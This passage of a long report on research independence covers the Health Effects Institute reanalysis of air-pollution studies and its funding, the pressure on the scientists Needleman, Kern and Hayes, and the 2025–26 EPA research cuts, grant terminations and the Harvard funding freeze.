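| Study | Adults enrolled | Original death-rate ratio | Reanalysis | Gap in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Increase in death rate per 10 micrograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 8,111 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 18.6 | 14 percent |
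| American Cancer Society | 552,138 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 24.5 | 7 percent |

The last column puts the reanalysis ratios on a common scale, assuming that each extra microgram raises the death rate by the same proportion. On that scale, the ACS estimate is half the Six Cities estimate, a larger relative difference than the one between the headline figures of 17 and 26 percent.

The close match mainly shows that nobody had fabricated the results or made a serious arithmetical mistake, since two teams that apply the same method to the same data should get the same answer. In the second phase, which was a harder test, Krewski's team tried new statistical models and added factors that the original analyses had left out, such as marital status and the hardness of the local water. Most of these barely changed the results, but a few changed them more.

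In the Six Cities data, accounting for the general fall in pollution over the years cut the ratio from 1.31 to 1.16, which was still statistically significant. In the ACS data, the link between fine particles and death weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, or for the tendency of neighbouring cities to resemble each other, and in some of these models it was no longer statistically significant. Sulphur dioxide was also associated with death, even after the team adjusted for particles. Because burning coal produces both, and sulphur dioxide turns into particles in the air, their effects are difficult to separate. The evidence that smoke from burning fuel is harmful remained strong, but it became somewhat less certain that fine particles in particular were responsible.

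Krewski's team also found that in both studies the link between pollution and death was stronger among people who had not finished high school, a pattern the original investigators had not detected. The ACS study may therefore have understated the national risk, because its participants, who were friends, relatives and neighbours of ACS volunteers, were better educated than Americans in general.

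HEI's reviewers had a more basic criticism of the Six Cities study. The researchers had measured pollution by city, so for most purposes they had six data points rather than 8,111. The reviewers thought six were too few to justify the regression used to estimate the effect of particles. The original investigators had understood this problem, which is partly why they helped develop the ACS study.

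Dockery, Pope and their colleagues welcomed the confirmation but thought the second phase had gone too far. They described parts of it as "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed" and warned that anyone who tries enough models will eventually find a spurious association. They argued that such reanalyses should be reserved for unusually serious disputes. This one took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication and cost about $1 million, which is too much for routine use but far less than the cost of a national air standard based on a mistake.

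Harvard continued to follow the cohort, and in *Reduction in Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*, Laden, Schwartz and colleagues (2006) found that mortality fell as air quality improved. This answered one of the earlier criticisms, that the original studies had not examined how changes in pollution affected deaths.

### Later fights over access

In October 1998, before the reanalysis was finished, Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a provision to a spending law that required federal agencies to release all data produced under their research grants through the Freedom of Information Act. Scientists objected that a company could use such requests to harass researchers or expose their subjects. In 1999 the White House budget office narrowed the provision to data behind published findings that an agency had used in making a rule or other legally binding decision. It also exempted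 medical and other private information, so critics gained no right to the personal records at the centre of the Six Cities dispute.

The demands returned in 2013, when the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the two studies. Republicans then introduced several bills to stop the agency from relying on research whose data outsiders could not examine. None became law, so the first Trump administration tried to get a similar result by regulation. The EPA proposed a science transparency rule in 2018 and issued the final version in January 2021. Under it, the agency would give less weight to studies of how harm varies with dose if outsiders could not get the data needed to check them. The administrator could grant exceptions.

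The rule did not mention the Six Cities study, but studies like it would have been among the most affected. Supporters could point out that researchers can often share data under restricted access, as Harvard had done with Krewski. Opponents answered that many older studies could not meet the requirement, because their participants had never agreed to wider access or because nobody could afford to prepare the files. An administrator who disliked a study's finding could also have refused to grant the study an exception.

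The rule lasted less than a month. The EPA had called it an internal procedure and put it into effect immediately. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, and others sued, and on 27 January a federal judge in Montana, Brian Morris, ruled that it was a substantive regulation that could not take effect so quickly. The EPA, by then under the Biden administration, conceded that it had lacked the authority to issue the rule as an internal procedure and asked Morris to cancel the rule, which he did on 1 February. He did not have to decide whether regulators should discount studies with confidential data, and the question remains open. In May 2025 President Trump's executive order on "gold standard science" again directed agencies to publish the data behind influential research, with exceptions for sensitive personal information.

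### Who could withdraw

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a small organisation. Its *Annual Report 2025* gives revenue of $13.3 million and expenses of $15.7 million for the year to June 2025. HEI also ran a $2.2 million deficit the year before.

| Source of revenue | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
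| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |

The EPA still provided more than half of the total in 2025, but most of its money went to research on oil and gas development. Its grants for the main programme had fallen by almost half and were well under half of what industry gave. The drop may simply reflect the end of an old five-year award, but the equal split no longer appeared in the accounts.

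The EPA has since formally renewed its support. HigherGov lists a new $15 million grant to HEI that runs from September 2025 to August 2030. That averages $3 million a year, more than the main programme received in 2025 but less than in 2024. The EPA's air office, which writes pollution rules, made the award while the agency was closing its own research office. The grant's stated goals include clean air, "American energy dominance" and American car jobs. HEI was still publishing research in 2026, and its latest annual report lists the EPA as a sponsor, but neither fact proves that the agency has made every payment on the new grant.

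Critics of joint funding can object that either sponsor could leave. If the vehicle makers left, the industry could dismiss HEI as an arm of the EPA, and if the EPA left, environmental groups could dismiss it as an arm of the industry. Either departure could therefore damage HEI's credibility as well as its budget. The vehicle makers pay voluntarily, so they could stop more easily than companies subject to a statutory levy, such as one on AI developers.

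HEI says it "exercises complete autonomy" over its priorities and conclusions, regardless of who funds it. That is a good answer to the charge that sponsors control its findings, but it would not protect the institute if a sponsor withdrew. Having many funders gives it some practical protection. Nineteen vehicle and engine makers now support the research programme, so losing one would do limited harm, and foundations and the World Bank support its international work. The EPA would be much harder to replace. At the end of June 2025 HEI had net assets of $5.9 million, of which donors had restricted $3.8 million to particular purposes. The remaining $2.1 million would have covered less than two months of its spending.

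## University posts under pressure: Needleman, Kern and Hayes

The Health Effects Institute let critics of the Six Cities study test its data without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Herbert Needleman, a professor of psychiatry and pediatrics at the University of Pittsburgh, had no such intermediary. In 1991 two psychologists who doubted his research on lead and children's intelligence accused him of scientific misconduct. He had tenure and kept his post, but the case took more than two years to resolve.

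David Kern and Tyrone Hayes had different kinds of protection. Kern, an occupational physician at Brown University, worked on a fixed-term contract and lost his position after reporting lung disease at a textile factory. Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a weedkiller disrupted the sexual development of frogs while he was studying it under a contract funded by its maker. He left the contract and kept his university job, but the company spent years trying to discredit him.

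### Needleman's study and its critics

Needleman measured lead in baby teeth, which record exposure even after the lead has left the blood. In 1979, while at Harvard, he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on tests of IQ, language and attention, although none had symptoms of poisoning. The gap averaged five or six IQ points, according to Pitt Med (2001), the magazine of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school. Needleman joined the school in 1981.

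A research organisation run by the lead and zinc industry asked Needleman for his data. He refused because he expected its staff to distort the results, though he shared the data with other scientists.

Needleman's most persistent critic was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. She had linked lead to lower IQ in 1974, but by 1981 she had concluded that any effect of low doses was minimal. According to Education Week (1992), her two main objections were that Needleman had left about 100 children out of his final results and had not properly accounted for other influences on intelligence. The first objection could have invalidated his findings, because a researcher who decides whom to exclude after seeing the scores can produce almost any result. Ernhart acknowledged receiving about $60,000 a year in research money from the lead industry's organisation for about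 six years.

The EPA examined the dispute in the 1980s. Needleman recalled that its reviewers first reported that neither his data nor Ernhart's supported any conclusion. The agency then paid for a reanalysis, and in 1986 it accepted his findings. Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist who worked on the data, said that the conclusions held even when he put the 100 excluded children back into the analysis.

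A lawsuit revived the dispute. In *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, Needleman (1992) describes how the Justice Department recruited him as a witness against three companies over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah. Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, were witnesses for the companies and spent two days in his laboratory examining his printouts. The case settled before trial for $63 million. Ernhart and Scarr then wrote a long document accusing him of unscientific conduct, and David Geneson, a lawyer at Hunton & Williams, sent it to the NIH. The firm had represented Du Pont and the Ethyl Corporation in disputes over lead additives.

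Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson (1993) defended the complaint in *On Being a Whistleblower*, arguing that scientists have a duty to report possible misconduct. They also objected that efforts to keep their observations secret had cut short their examination of the data. Their links to industry are a good reason to check their claims carefully, but not to dismiss them, since someone with a financial interest can still notice a real mistake.

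### The inquiry at Pittsburgh

The NIH referred the complaint to the university, and in October 1991 the dean of medicine told Needleman that an inquiry was under way. In an interview that the San Francisco Medical Society published in 2006, he recalled that the university locked his filing cabinets and that he had to call an official whenever he wanted to see his own data.

Two epidemiologists and a statistician repeated Needleman's calculations and got the same results. They found no fraud, falsification or plagiarism, but said they could not exclude misrepresentation, because he might have chosen cases and statistical models that favoured finding an effect of lead. The university then opened a full investigation.

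Needleman asked for a hearing board with outside experts in his field, the removal of two members with professional ties to his accusers, and a public hearing. The university refused all three requests. The faculty assembly and senate both voted unanimously for a public hearing, nearly 400 scientists signed a petition, and Needleman sued in federal court. University Times, Pittsburgh's staff newspaper, reports that university policy called for closed hearings but that the chancellor agreed to a public one in 1992.

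The hearing took place on 13 and 14 April. Needleman questioned his accusers himself, because his lawyer could sit beside him but not speak. Ernhart had criticised him for not adjusting for the children's ages. When he asked whether her own 1981 paper had adjusted for age, she replied that her study was irrelevant. Scarr agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct.

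Needleman also produced a line of computer code that appeared 24 times in the printouts Ernhart and Scarr had examined. It excluded any child who had had a head injury or lead poisoning, or whose family spoke a language other than English at home. He said this proved that nobody had picked the children by hand. The code shows that he applied the same rule to every child, but not when he chose the rule. Better evidence on the timing came from Hugh Pitcher, who had analysed the data for the EPA. *Lead Lies and Data Tape* quotes him as saying that the exclusions were in the study's protocol and that the researchers made them before they knew the children's IQs.

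On 20 May the board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Needleman's own article ends with that finding, but Pitt Med adds that the investigating committee told him to correct published descriptions of his methods and to give interested scholars his complete data. In March 1994 the federal Office of Research Integrity also cleared him of misconduct, but it found that he had misrepresented his procedures and published graphs that misplotted the results, according to Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*.

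Needleman later admitted to some of this in a long interview with the historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, which Macedo-Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues (2025) translated into Portuguese in *Enfrentando a Indústria do Chumbo*. He said that halfway through the study he changed which children counted as having high lead, and that his paper did not make this clear. He insisted that the change had no effect on the results.

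The critics were therefore right that the paper contained errors, which 12 years of ordinary scientific debate had not corrected. But their most serious suspicion, that Needleman had selected children to get the answer he wanted, was wrong. A confidential reanalysis like Krewski's could probably have found the same errors without threatening anyone's career. Needleman made that harder by refusing to give his data to the industry, though he could have offered it to a neutral third party.

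### What tenure did for Needleman

The university took seven months to clear Needleman, and the federal office took another 22. He wrote that such an investigation can keep a scientist from almost any other research for long periods. In his article he gave no figure for his legal costs, but he argued that universities should provide the accused with a lawyer, which suggests that his did not. A newspaper reported that a trust fund covered his accusers' legal expenses and that they did not know who had contributed to it.

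Needleman's federal grants continued, although a finding of misconduct could have barred him from receiving more. The NIH, which funded some of his work, had requested the investigation. The faculty handbook promised a public statement for anyone cleared by an inquiry, but Needleman said the university never issued one. It later gave him an award for community service, which he said came with $2,000.

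Tenure mattered most when Needleman sued the chancellor. A researcher whose contract was about to expire could hardly have done that and expected a renewal. Needleman asked afterwards, "what is going to happen to somebody who doesn't have tenure?" Tenure did less for his relations with colleagues. The dean of public health, an old friend, avoided him throughout the case and later admitted he had been afraid. Needleman's main support came from outside his field, from professors in the liberal arts.

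### Kern and flock worker's lung

Flock is nylon fibre cut into very short pieces, which manufacturers glue to fabric to make velvety upholstery. In 1994 a doctor referred a textile worker with an unexplained lung disease to David Kern, who directed Brown University's occupational medicine programme and had founded the occupational health service at Memorial Hospital in Pawtucket, Rhode Island. The worker's employer, Microfibres, let Kern visit its factory but asked him to sign an "Agreement of Secrecy and Confidentiality" covering trade secrets, according to *Brown University Protects Company Fires Researcher*, an article by the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

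Kern did not find the cause on that visit. Early in 1996 he learned of a second case at the same factory. Both workers had interstitial lung disease, in which the tissue around the air sacs becomes inflamed and may scar. The disease is rare enough that two cases in one small workforce suggested a common cause. Kern urged the company to call in the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies workplace hazards. Its managers did so on 28 February 1996, according to the NIOSH report by Washko, Burkhart and Piacitelli. Microfibres deserves some credit for inviting a government investigation whose results would be public.

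The conflict began when Kern wrote an abstract for the American Thoracic Society's May 1997 meeting to tell other doctors about the outbreak. Microfibres threatened to sue, arguing that the 1994 agreement covered his findings. Kern thought that an agreement about trade secrets from one visit could not prevent him from reporting an outbreak he discovered two years later. A dean at Brown sided with the company on the agreement and advised him to withdraw the abstract. The hospital also opposed publication, but Kern presented his findings anyway.

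The hospital closed Kern's occupational health programme, and he learned that his contract would not continue after it expired in 1999. CAUT's headline says that Brown fired him, but the article describes him as still directing the university's programme. The difference matters because the hospital probably did not have to prove cause to let his contract lapse. *More on David Kern affair at Brown* (2007) quotes Kern's list of grievances, which includes interference with his care of patients and "immediate termination of our occupational health program". Well before he lost his salary, he had lost the service that brought him patients and gave him a reason to visit factories.

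On 21 May 1997 Brown University (1997) declared its "full and unequivocal support" for Kern's academic freedom and his right to publish. Brown also noted in the statement that his employer was Memorial Hospital, which ran the service that depended on his post. Brown could therefore defend his right to publish without promising him a job.

Other evidence soon supported Kern. *Flock worker's lung* (Kern, Crausman and colleagues, 1998) described the illness as a chronic disease of the nylon flocking industry. By the middle of that year doctors had diagnosed interstitial lung disease in ten employees of the Rhode Island plant, one of them in 1985. The diagnoses came between four months and eight years after the first symptoms. Doctors had also reported an outbreak at a flock plant in Ontario and two cases in Massachusetts, and NIOSH brought lung specialists together to compare the tissue. Workers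 at other plants had an interest in hearing about the disease early, since doctors who did not know of it could easily mistake it for something else.

NIOSH could investigate without signing a confidentiality agreement like Kern's, because federal law gives it the right to enter workplaces. A university physician has no such right, so a company can require secrecy before letting the physician in.

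### Hayes and atrazine

American farmers apply the herbicide atrazine to more than half of the country's corn. The herbicide's manufacturer, which later became part of Syngenta, asked Hayes to test it on frogs in 1997 or 1998, depending on the account. He was an assistant professor and an expert on frog hormones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Syngenta Harassed the Scientist Who Exposed Risks of its Herbicide Atrazine* reports that he expected to find nothing because he assumed the company would not have hired him if it expected a problem.

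The contract went through a consulting firm, EcoRisk. By Hayes's account, it let the sponsor decide whether and when he could publish. When he found abnormalities, he said, the company stalled by asking for more work. Syngenta denied trying to suppress anything, and a request to repeat a surprising experiment can be reasonable. Hayes resigned from the project in late 2000 and repeated the experiments with money from other sources, including the NSF. He could do this because anyone can buy atrazine and the African clawed frog is a standard laboratory animal.

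In 2002 Hayes reported that 16 to 20 percent of frogs exposed as tadpoles to at least 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine in water developed abnormal sex organs, some with both testes and ovaries. The US drinking water limit is 30 times higher, at 3 parts per billion. At 1 part per billion or more, exposed males had a smaller larynx, which male frogs use to call for mates. Adult males exposed to 25 parts per billion had about a tenth of the normal testosterone.

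Hayes made his most striking claim in 2010, when he reported raising 40 genetically male frogs in water with 2.5 parts per billion of atrazine. About 10 percent became females that could mate with normal males and lay viable eggs. All their offspring were male, as expected when both parents are genetically male.

Other scientists had trouble reproducing the earlier results. *Atrazine Exposure and Reproductive Dysfunction through the Hypothalamus-Pituitary-Gonadal (HPG) Axis*, a review of the evidence, lists several experiments on the same species at 0.1 to 100 parts per billion that found no change in sex ratios or sex organs. In 2007 the EPA concluded that atrazine did not harm the development of frogs' sex organs, relying mainly on tests that Syngenta had paid for at two laboratories. The sponsorship is a reason for caution, but the tests had to meet demanding EPA requirements and were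 larger and more standardised than most academic experiments.

The remaining evidence is mixed. One experiment listed in *A Qualitative Meta-Analysis Reveals Consistent Effects of Atrazine* found more malformed sex organs at 25 parts per billion but not at 1 or 10, which supports an effect, but not at Hayes's lowest dose. The same table includes studies of wild frogs. One species had more egg cells in its testes at sites with atrazine, but a survey of mostly another species found no increase in animals with both male and female reproductive tissue. In Canada, Langlois, Carew and colleagues (2009) exposed leopard frog tadpoles in outdoor tanks to 0.1 and 1.8 parts per billion. *Low Levels of the Herbicide Atrazine Alter Sex Ratios* reports that sex ratios changed and fewer tadpoles completed their development. The evidence that atrazine can disturb amphibian reproduction is reasonably strong,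 but the evidence for Hayes's claim that 0.1 parts per billion harms clawed frogs is much weaker.

### What Syngenta's documents showed

By 2001 Hayes was telling his students to hang up the phone if they heard a click and had started carrying an audio recorder to meetings, according to the New Yorker article excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *After Tyrone Hayes Said Atrazine Was Harmful, Its Maker Pursued Him*. Water suppliers later sued Syngenta over atrazine, and a court unsealed company papers that showed he had some reason for concern.

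Howard (2013) reports that Syngenta commissioned a psychological profile of Hayes and hired a detective agency to investigate scientists on a federal advisory panel. The company also kept a list of 130 people and groups it could recruit as apparently independent experts. The papers are strong evidence that Syngenta set out to discredit Hayes. They do not show whether anyone tapped his telephone, and they have no bearing on whether his frog experiments were correct.

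Hayes also gave the company material to use against him by sending its staff taunting and sometimes vulgar emails, some modelled on the lyrics of the rapper DMX. Dalton describes in *E-mails on health effects of herbicide draw on rapper's lexicon* how Syngenta included them in an ethics complaint to senior University of California officials in July 2010. Hayes said that a heated encounter with a Syngenta scientist had prompted the emails, which the scientist denied. Hayes was a tenured professor by then, and he kept his job. An assistant professor who sent the same emails could have been denied tenure without learning how much they had counted.

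### Pressures that leave a post intact

Of the four main pressures in these cases, tenure reliably protects against only one.

| Pressure | Where it arose | What tenure does |
|---|---|---|
| Non-renewal | Kern's contract at the hospital | Prevents it, since the appointment has no end date |
| Confidentiality clause | Kern's factory visit; Hayes's contract | Nothing, because a signed agreement binds a tenured professor too |
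| Misconduct complaint | Needleman's 1979 study | Preserves the salary during the inquiry, but does not prevent or shorten it |
| Legal cost | Needleman's lawsuit; the threat to sue Kern | Nothing, unless the university pays |

A rule against contracts that restrict publication would have caught Hayes's contract only if the university had reviewed it, and the university could easily miss a form that a physician signs to enter a factory. A safer agreement would protect manufacturing secrets but explicitly allow the researcher to report any danger to health.

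Misconduct procedures are harder to fix. Needleman proposed that universities should screen out harassing complaints, draw most of the investigators from outside the university and let the accused choose a public hearing. As chairman of Pittsburgh's committee on tenure and academic freedom, he later pressed for public hearings for others, but administrators cited federal guidelines that favoured closed ones, according to University Times. However, a junior researcher who suspects a powerful professor of fraud may stay silent if reporting it means facing the professor at a public hearing in front of the press.

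A university can also isolate a professor without dismissing him. Needleman described the case of Erdem Cantekin, a tenured colleague and the scientific director of a well-funded study of ear infections in children. Needleman said that Cantekin objected when the other researchers wanted to publish a slight benefit from a drug after enrolling 500 patients instead of the planned 1,000. The university could not fire him, so it took him off the project and moved him to an office in a former supermarket, with a filing cabinet and a telephone. Cantekin sued and won substantial compensation. Needleman's account is sympathetic, as he was Cantekin's friend and ate lunch with him every week.

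Government agencies can stop a scientist from advising them without affecting her job, as they did with Patterson and Rowland. *The Case of Deborah Rice* (Needleman, 2008) describes the EPA's removal of a toxicologist who worked for the state of Maine. Rice had chaired an outside panel reviewing deca, a flame retardant. In May 2007 a chemical industry association complained that she could not be impartial because she had urged Maine's legislature to phase the chemical out. The EPA dismissed her, deleted her comments and reissued the report with only those of the other four reviewers. An agency can reasonably ask whether a reviewer has already made up her mind, but Representative John Dingell, who was investigating the agency's panels, pointed out that the EPA routinely used reviewers who worked for the chemical industry. Rice's state job gave her no way to restore her comments to the federal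 report.

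## Withdrawal of public support: the EPA's research office and federal grants

In July 2025, the EPA announced that it would close its research office. The office's scientists had no other employer, unlike Deborah Rice, who still had her job with the state of Maine when the EPA removed her from its flame retardant panel. Also in 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump cancelled thousands of research grants and froze most of Harvard's federal research money. These government actions stopped research, some of which companies had objected to for years.

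### What the research office did

The Office of Research and Development had supplied the science behind EPA rules since the agency's founding in 1970. It cost roughly half a billion dollars a year. Fox LA's *EPA's research and development office eliminated; thousands laid off* (2025) reports that it had 1,540 positions at 10 facilities and describes it as insulated from politics by design. The offices that wrote rules on air, water and chemicals could ask its scientists questions but did not manage them.

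One of the EPA research office's best-known findings came from the Cape Fear River in North Carolina. Starting in 2012, Mark Strynar, Andrew Lindstrom and their colleagues sampled the river downstream of a chemical plant near Fayetteville. They did not need the plant owner's permission because the river was open to the public. Using mass spectrometers precise enough to identify compounds they had not known to look for, they found GenX and several related PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" used in non-stick coatings. University collaborators then showed that ordinary treatment did not remove these compounds from drinking water.

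The office also studied wildfire smoke and the effect of fracking on drinking water. *EPA Says It Will Eliminate Its Scientific Research Arm* (Friedman and Joselow, 2025) notes that the office's findings often justified stricter rules and drew objections from chemical manufacturers and other industries. The office's independence was imperfect even before 2025. In a 2015 draft of the fracking study, the EPA said there was no evidence of widespread effects on drinking water. Its outside advisers objected that the data did not support such a broad statement, and the agency left it out of the final version.

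The office also housed the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a programme that works out what harm a chemical does and at what dose. State and federal health agencies used IRIS assessments in their own rules, so closing the office affected regulators outside the EPA.

### How the EPA closed it

The EPA (2025) announced the layoffs on 18 July and said its whole reorganisation would save $748.8 million. That is more than the research office cost in a year, so much of the saving must have come from elsewhere. The agency expected its total workforce to fall from 16,155 in January to 12,448, a cut of 23 percent.

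The number of scientists who left is less clear. EHN's *Trump administration moves to shut down EPA science office* reports that more than 325 of the office's staff had left by the time of the announcement. Truthout's *Trump's Attack on Science Escalates With Firing of Entire National Science Board* (2026), an openly hostile account that relies on New York Times reporting, says that by April 2026 the EPA had laid off, retired early or reassigned more than 1,500 scientists. That figure probably includes support staff, since it covers nearly every position in the office, and it does not separate those who left the agency from those who moved within it. Some of the moves also ended research careers. A doctor who specialised in lung disease was moved to a financial job, and an epidemiologist to one issuing hazardous waste permits.

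The EPA said it was strengthening its science by moving hundreds of experts into the offices that write rules. It also created an Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, which would put research "at the forefront of rulemakings". There is a reasonable case for this, because a regulator with a legal deadline needs answers to particular questions, and a separate research office may prefer to pursue its own. *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (Arcand, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency was still pointing to work on PFAS, microplastics and alternatives to animal testing.

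However, the new unit sits within the office of the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, a political appointee. In *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, Graham (2026) reports that an agency official acknowledged the administration's influence on the agency's research. Scientists who moved to a rule-writing office now work for managers who may be trying to repeal the rule their data supports. In September 2025, political appointees told scientists in the EPA's water office to stop work on papers headed for publication until the papers had gone through a new review, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Engadget's *EPA scientists were reportedly ordered to halt publication of research papers*. Only papers for which journals had already sent proofs were exempt.

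The future of IRIS was still unclear in February 2026, five months after the reorganisation formally began, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026).

### Cancelled grants and the two courts

University scientists were further removed from the government but still relied on its money. In the spring of 2025, the National Science Foundation ended more than 1,500 grants, originally worth over $1 billion. The National Institutes of Health ended more than a thousand, according to Manatt's *Supreme Court Allows NIH Grant Terminations* (2025). Many of these concerned diversity, gender identity, HIV or COVID-19. The University of Washington's *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation* (2025) puts the money at stake at $783 million, while *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* (Robbins, Henthorne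 and colleagues, 2025) puts it at nearly $1 billion.

Researchers and a group of states sued in Massachusetts, where a federal judge found the NIH's actions arbitrary and ordered it to restore the grants. The government argued that he had no power to do so because the Tucker Act of 1887 generally requires people seeking money from the government under a contract to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialised court in Washington.

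The Supreme Court split on this in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). Four justices thought the ordinary district court could hear the whole case, and four thought it all belonged in the claims court. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with neither group, and Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* explains that her view decided the outcome. In her view, a district court may strike down the policy behind a cancellation, but a claim for the cancelled grant itself goes to the claims court. The justices therefore left the ruling against the NIH's policy in place and let the agency keep withholding the money while the appeal continued.

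The split makes recovering a grant slow and expensive. A separate law generally stops the claims court from hearing a case while the same dispute is pending elsewhere, so MSLaw advises that grantees will in practice have to drop one suit before filing the other. The claims court can award money but usually cannot order an agency to restart a project. An NIH grant legally belongs to the university, so a researcher may have no claim if the university prefers not to sue. Damages paid three years later would not bring back a laboratory's staff or fill a gap in its measurements.

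In an article on the history of government grants, Woolhandler (2026) argues that the district court was right to ask whether the NIH had acted rationally. The Supreme Court's order was only provisional, but lower courts have followed it. In September 2026 a judge struck down the policy behind about $600 million in cancelled teacher-training grants but did not restore the money (Associated Press, *Judge strikes down Trump policy that cut millions in teacher-training money*).

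Grantees have done better when they challenged the government's reason for ending grants. Another Massachusetts judge ruled that the administration could not terminate existing grants solely because the president's priorities had changed. In November 2026 she refused to suspend that judgment and criticised the government for deliberately slowing the case (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). An appeals court also refused to suspend it on 3 December (Ferrarin, 2026, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*), so the judgment remains in force while the government appeals.

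### The freeze on Harvard

In April 2025 Harvard, which ran the Six Cities study, rejected a list of government demands about its governance, admissions and handling of protests. The Trump administration then froze more than $2.2 billion in grants to the university, citing antisemitism on campus, and began sending termination letters in May. The freeze applied regardless of what a scientist studied or had found. Tenured professors kept their posts but could lose the money for their staff and samples.

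Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September 2025 that the cuts to Harvard's funding were illegal retaliation, noting that the research had little connection to discrimination against Jews. More than $2.6 billion in funding had resumed by the time judges heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026). By then the government was mainly arguing that Harvard had sued in the wrong court. Its lawyer told the judges "there's no First Amendment right to money", as The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports. Harvard answered that a claim of retaliation does not depend on the terms of a contract. At least two of the three judges questioned the government's position sharply, but no decision had appeared by early December.

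The Harvard case weakens one of the lessons of Clair Patterson's career, that a scientist with several public funders can survive the loss of a sponsor. Harvard's scientists also held grants from several agencies, but the White House could direct all of those agencies at once. Having several federal grants may therefore offer a researcher little more protection than having one if the university has angered the president.

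Other funders could not easily fill a gap of this size. Harvard, the richest American university, set aside $250 million of its own money for affected research, about a ninth of the sum first frozen. Most universities could not have set aside that much or afforded the lawsuit. A grant from a foundation, a state government or a foreign agency would diversify a hazard researcher's funding more than another federal grant would, even if it were much smaller.

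### What Congress provided and what scientists received

The president also asked Congress to cut funding for civilian research and development to $46.8 billion in 2026, 36 percent below the $73 billion enacted for 2025, according to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a 'generational loss,' nonprofit says* (2026). Congress rejected most of the cuts in January 2026. The Senate's bill for 2027, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, would keep funding for the three agencies that supported the ozone expeditions about the same or raise it slightly.

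| Agency | President's request, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 | Senate bill, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | $18.8 billion | $24.4 billion | $24.9 billion |
| NOAA | about $4.5 billion | $6.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| National Science Foundation | $3.9 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |

The president requested $41 billion for the NIH for 2027, compared with a current budget of just over $47 billion, according to Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*. None of the 2027 figures is final. By late November the House had passed three of its twelve spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), by the law firm Akin. A stopgap law funds the government at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House was preparing for another stopgap to last until 31 March, which would leave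 the decision to a Congress with Democratic majorities.

Research money that Congress appropriates may not reach a laboratory. Science agencies committed 24 percent less to project grants in 2025 than in 2024, though Congress had not cut funding by that much. The National Science Foundation has lost about a third of its staff, leaving fewer people to process applications. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which releases appropriated money to agencies, can also delay it. Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OMB was withholding more than $465 million from the government's education research institute, about six months after the institute should have had access to it.

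The White House has also used "pocket rescissions". The president may ask Congress to cancel funding and withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress decides. If he asks within 45 days of the end of the fiscal year, the money can expire before Congress acts. Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming* describes the president's request to cancel $810 million, sent on 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended. Most of the money was for refugee assistance, but the same method would work on a research budget.

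### Who chooses the projects

Until recently, political appointees rarely reviewed individual research grants. An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to have senior appointees review new awards and to treat scientific reviewers' scores as advice. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed to write much of this into the government's general grant rules. *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (Vergano, 2026) reports that appointees would make the final decision on research grants.

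The proposal would also expand agencies' power to end grants "for convenience", which would remove much of the legal difference between a grant and a contract. An agency could then end a hazard researcher's five-year grant in the second year because her early results were unwelcome, without having to show that she had done anything wrong.

Congress used the stopgap law to block the rule until 11 December. But Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 organisations say that the National Science Foundation and the Education Department have proposed similar rules. They add that NASA and three other departments have tried to put parts of the proposal into their grant policies. In September the White House drafted an order that would have let appointees block NIH grants, but it backed away within days after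 Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate's spending committee, objected.

The administration mainly argues that an elected president's appointees, rather than unelected review panels, should decide whether a project is worth public money. Officials also say that reviewers have approved ideological work. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Is Trump's Draft Executive Order on NIH Grants?*, which draws on New York Times reporting, quotes Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, describing early cancellations as aimed at "politicized expressions of devotion to a particular ideology". It also reports that he opposes giving appointees a veto over individual grants, so the administration is not united on this.

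Voters also elect Congress, which decides how much to spend and on what, and which had just voted to delay the rule. Elected officials have always been able to set broad priorities, such as more money for cancer or less for climate research. But reviewing individual awards lets an appointee reject one proposal on a fuel's health effects while approving the rest of the programme. An administration committed to expanding production of that fuel has a stake in what the study would find, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with studies of radiation.

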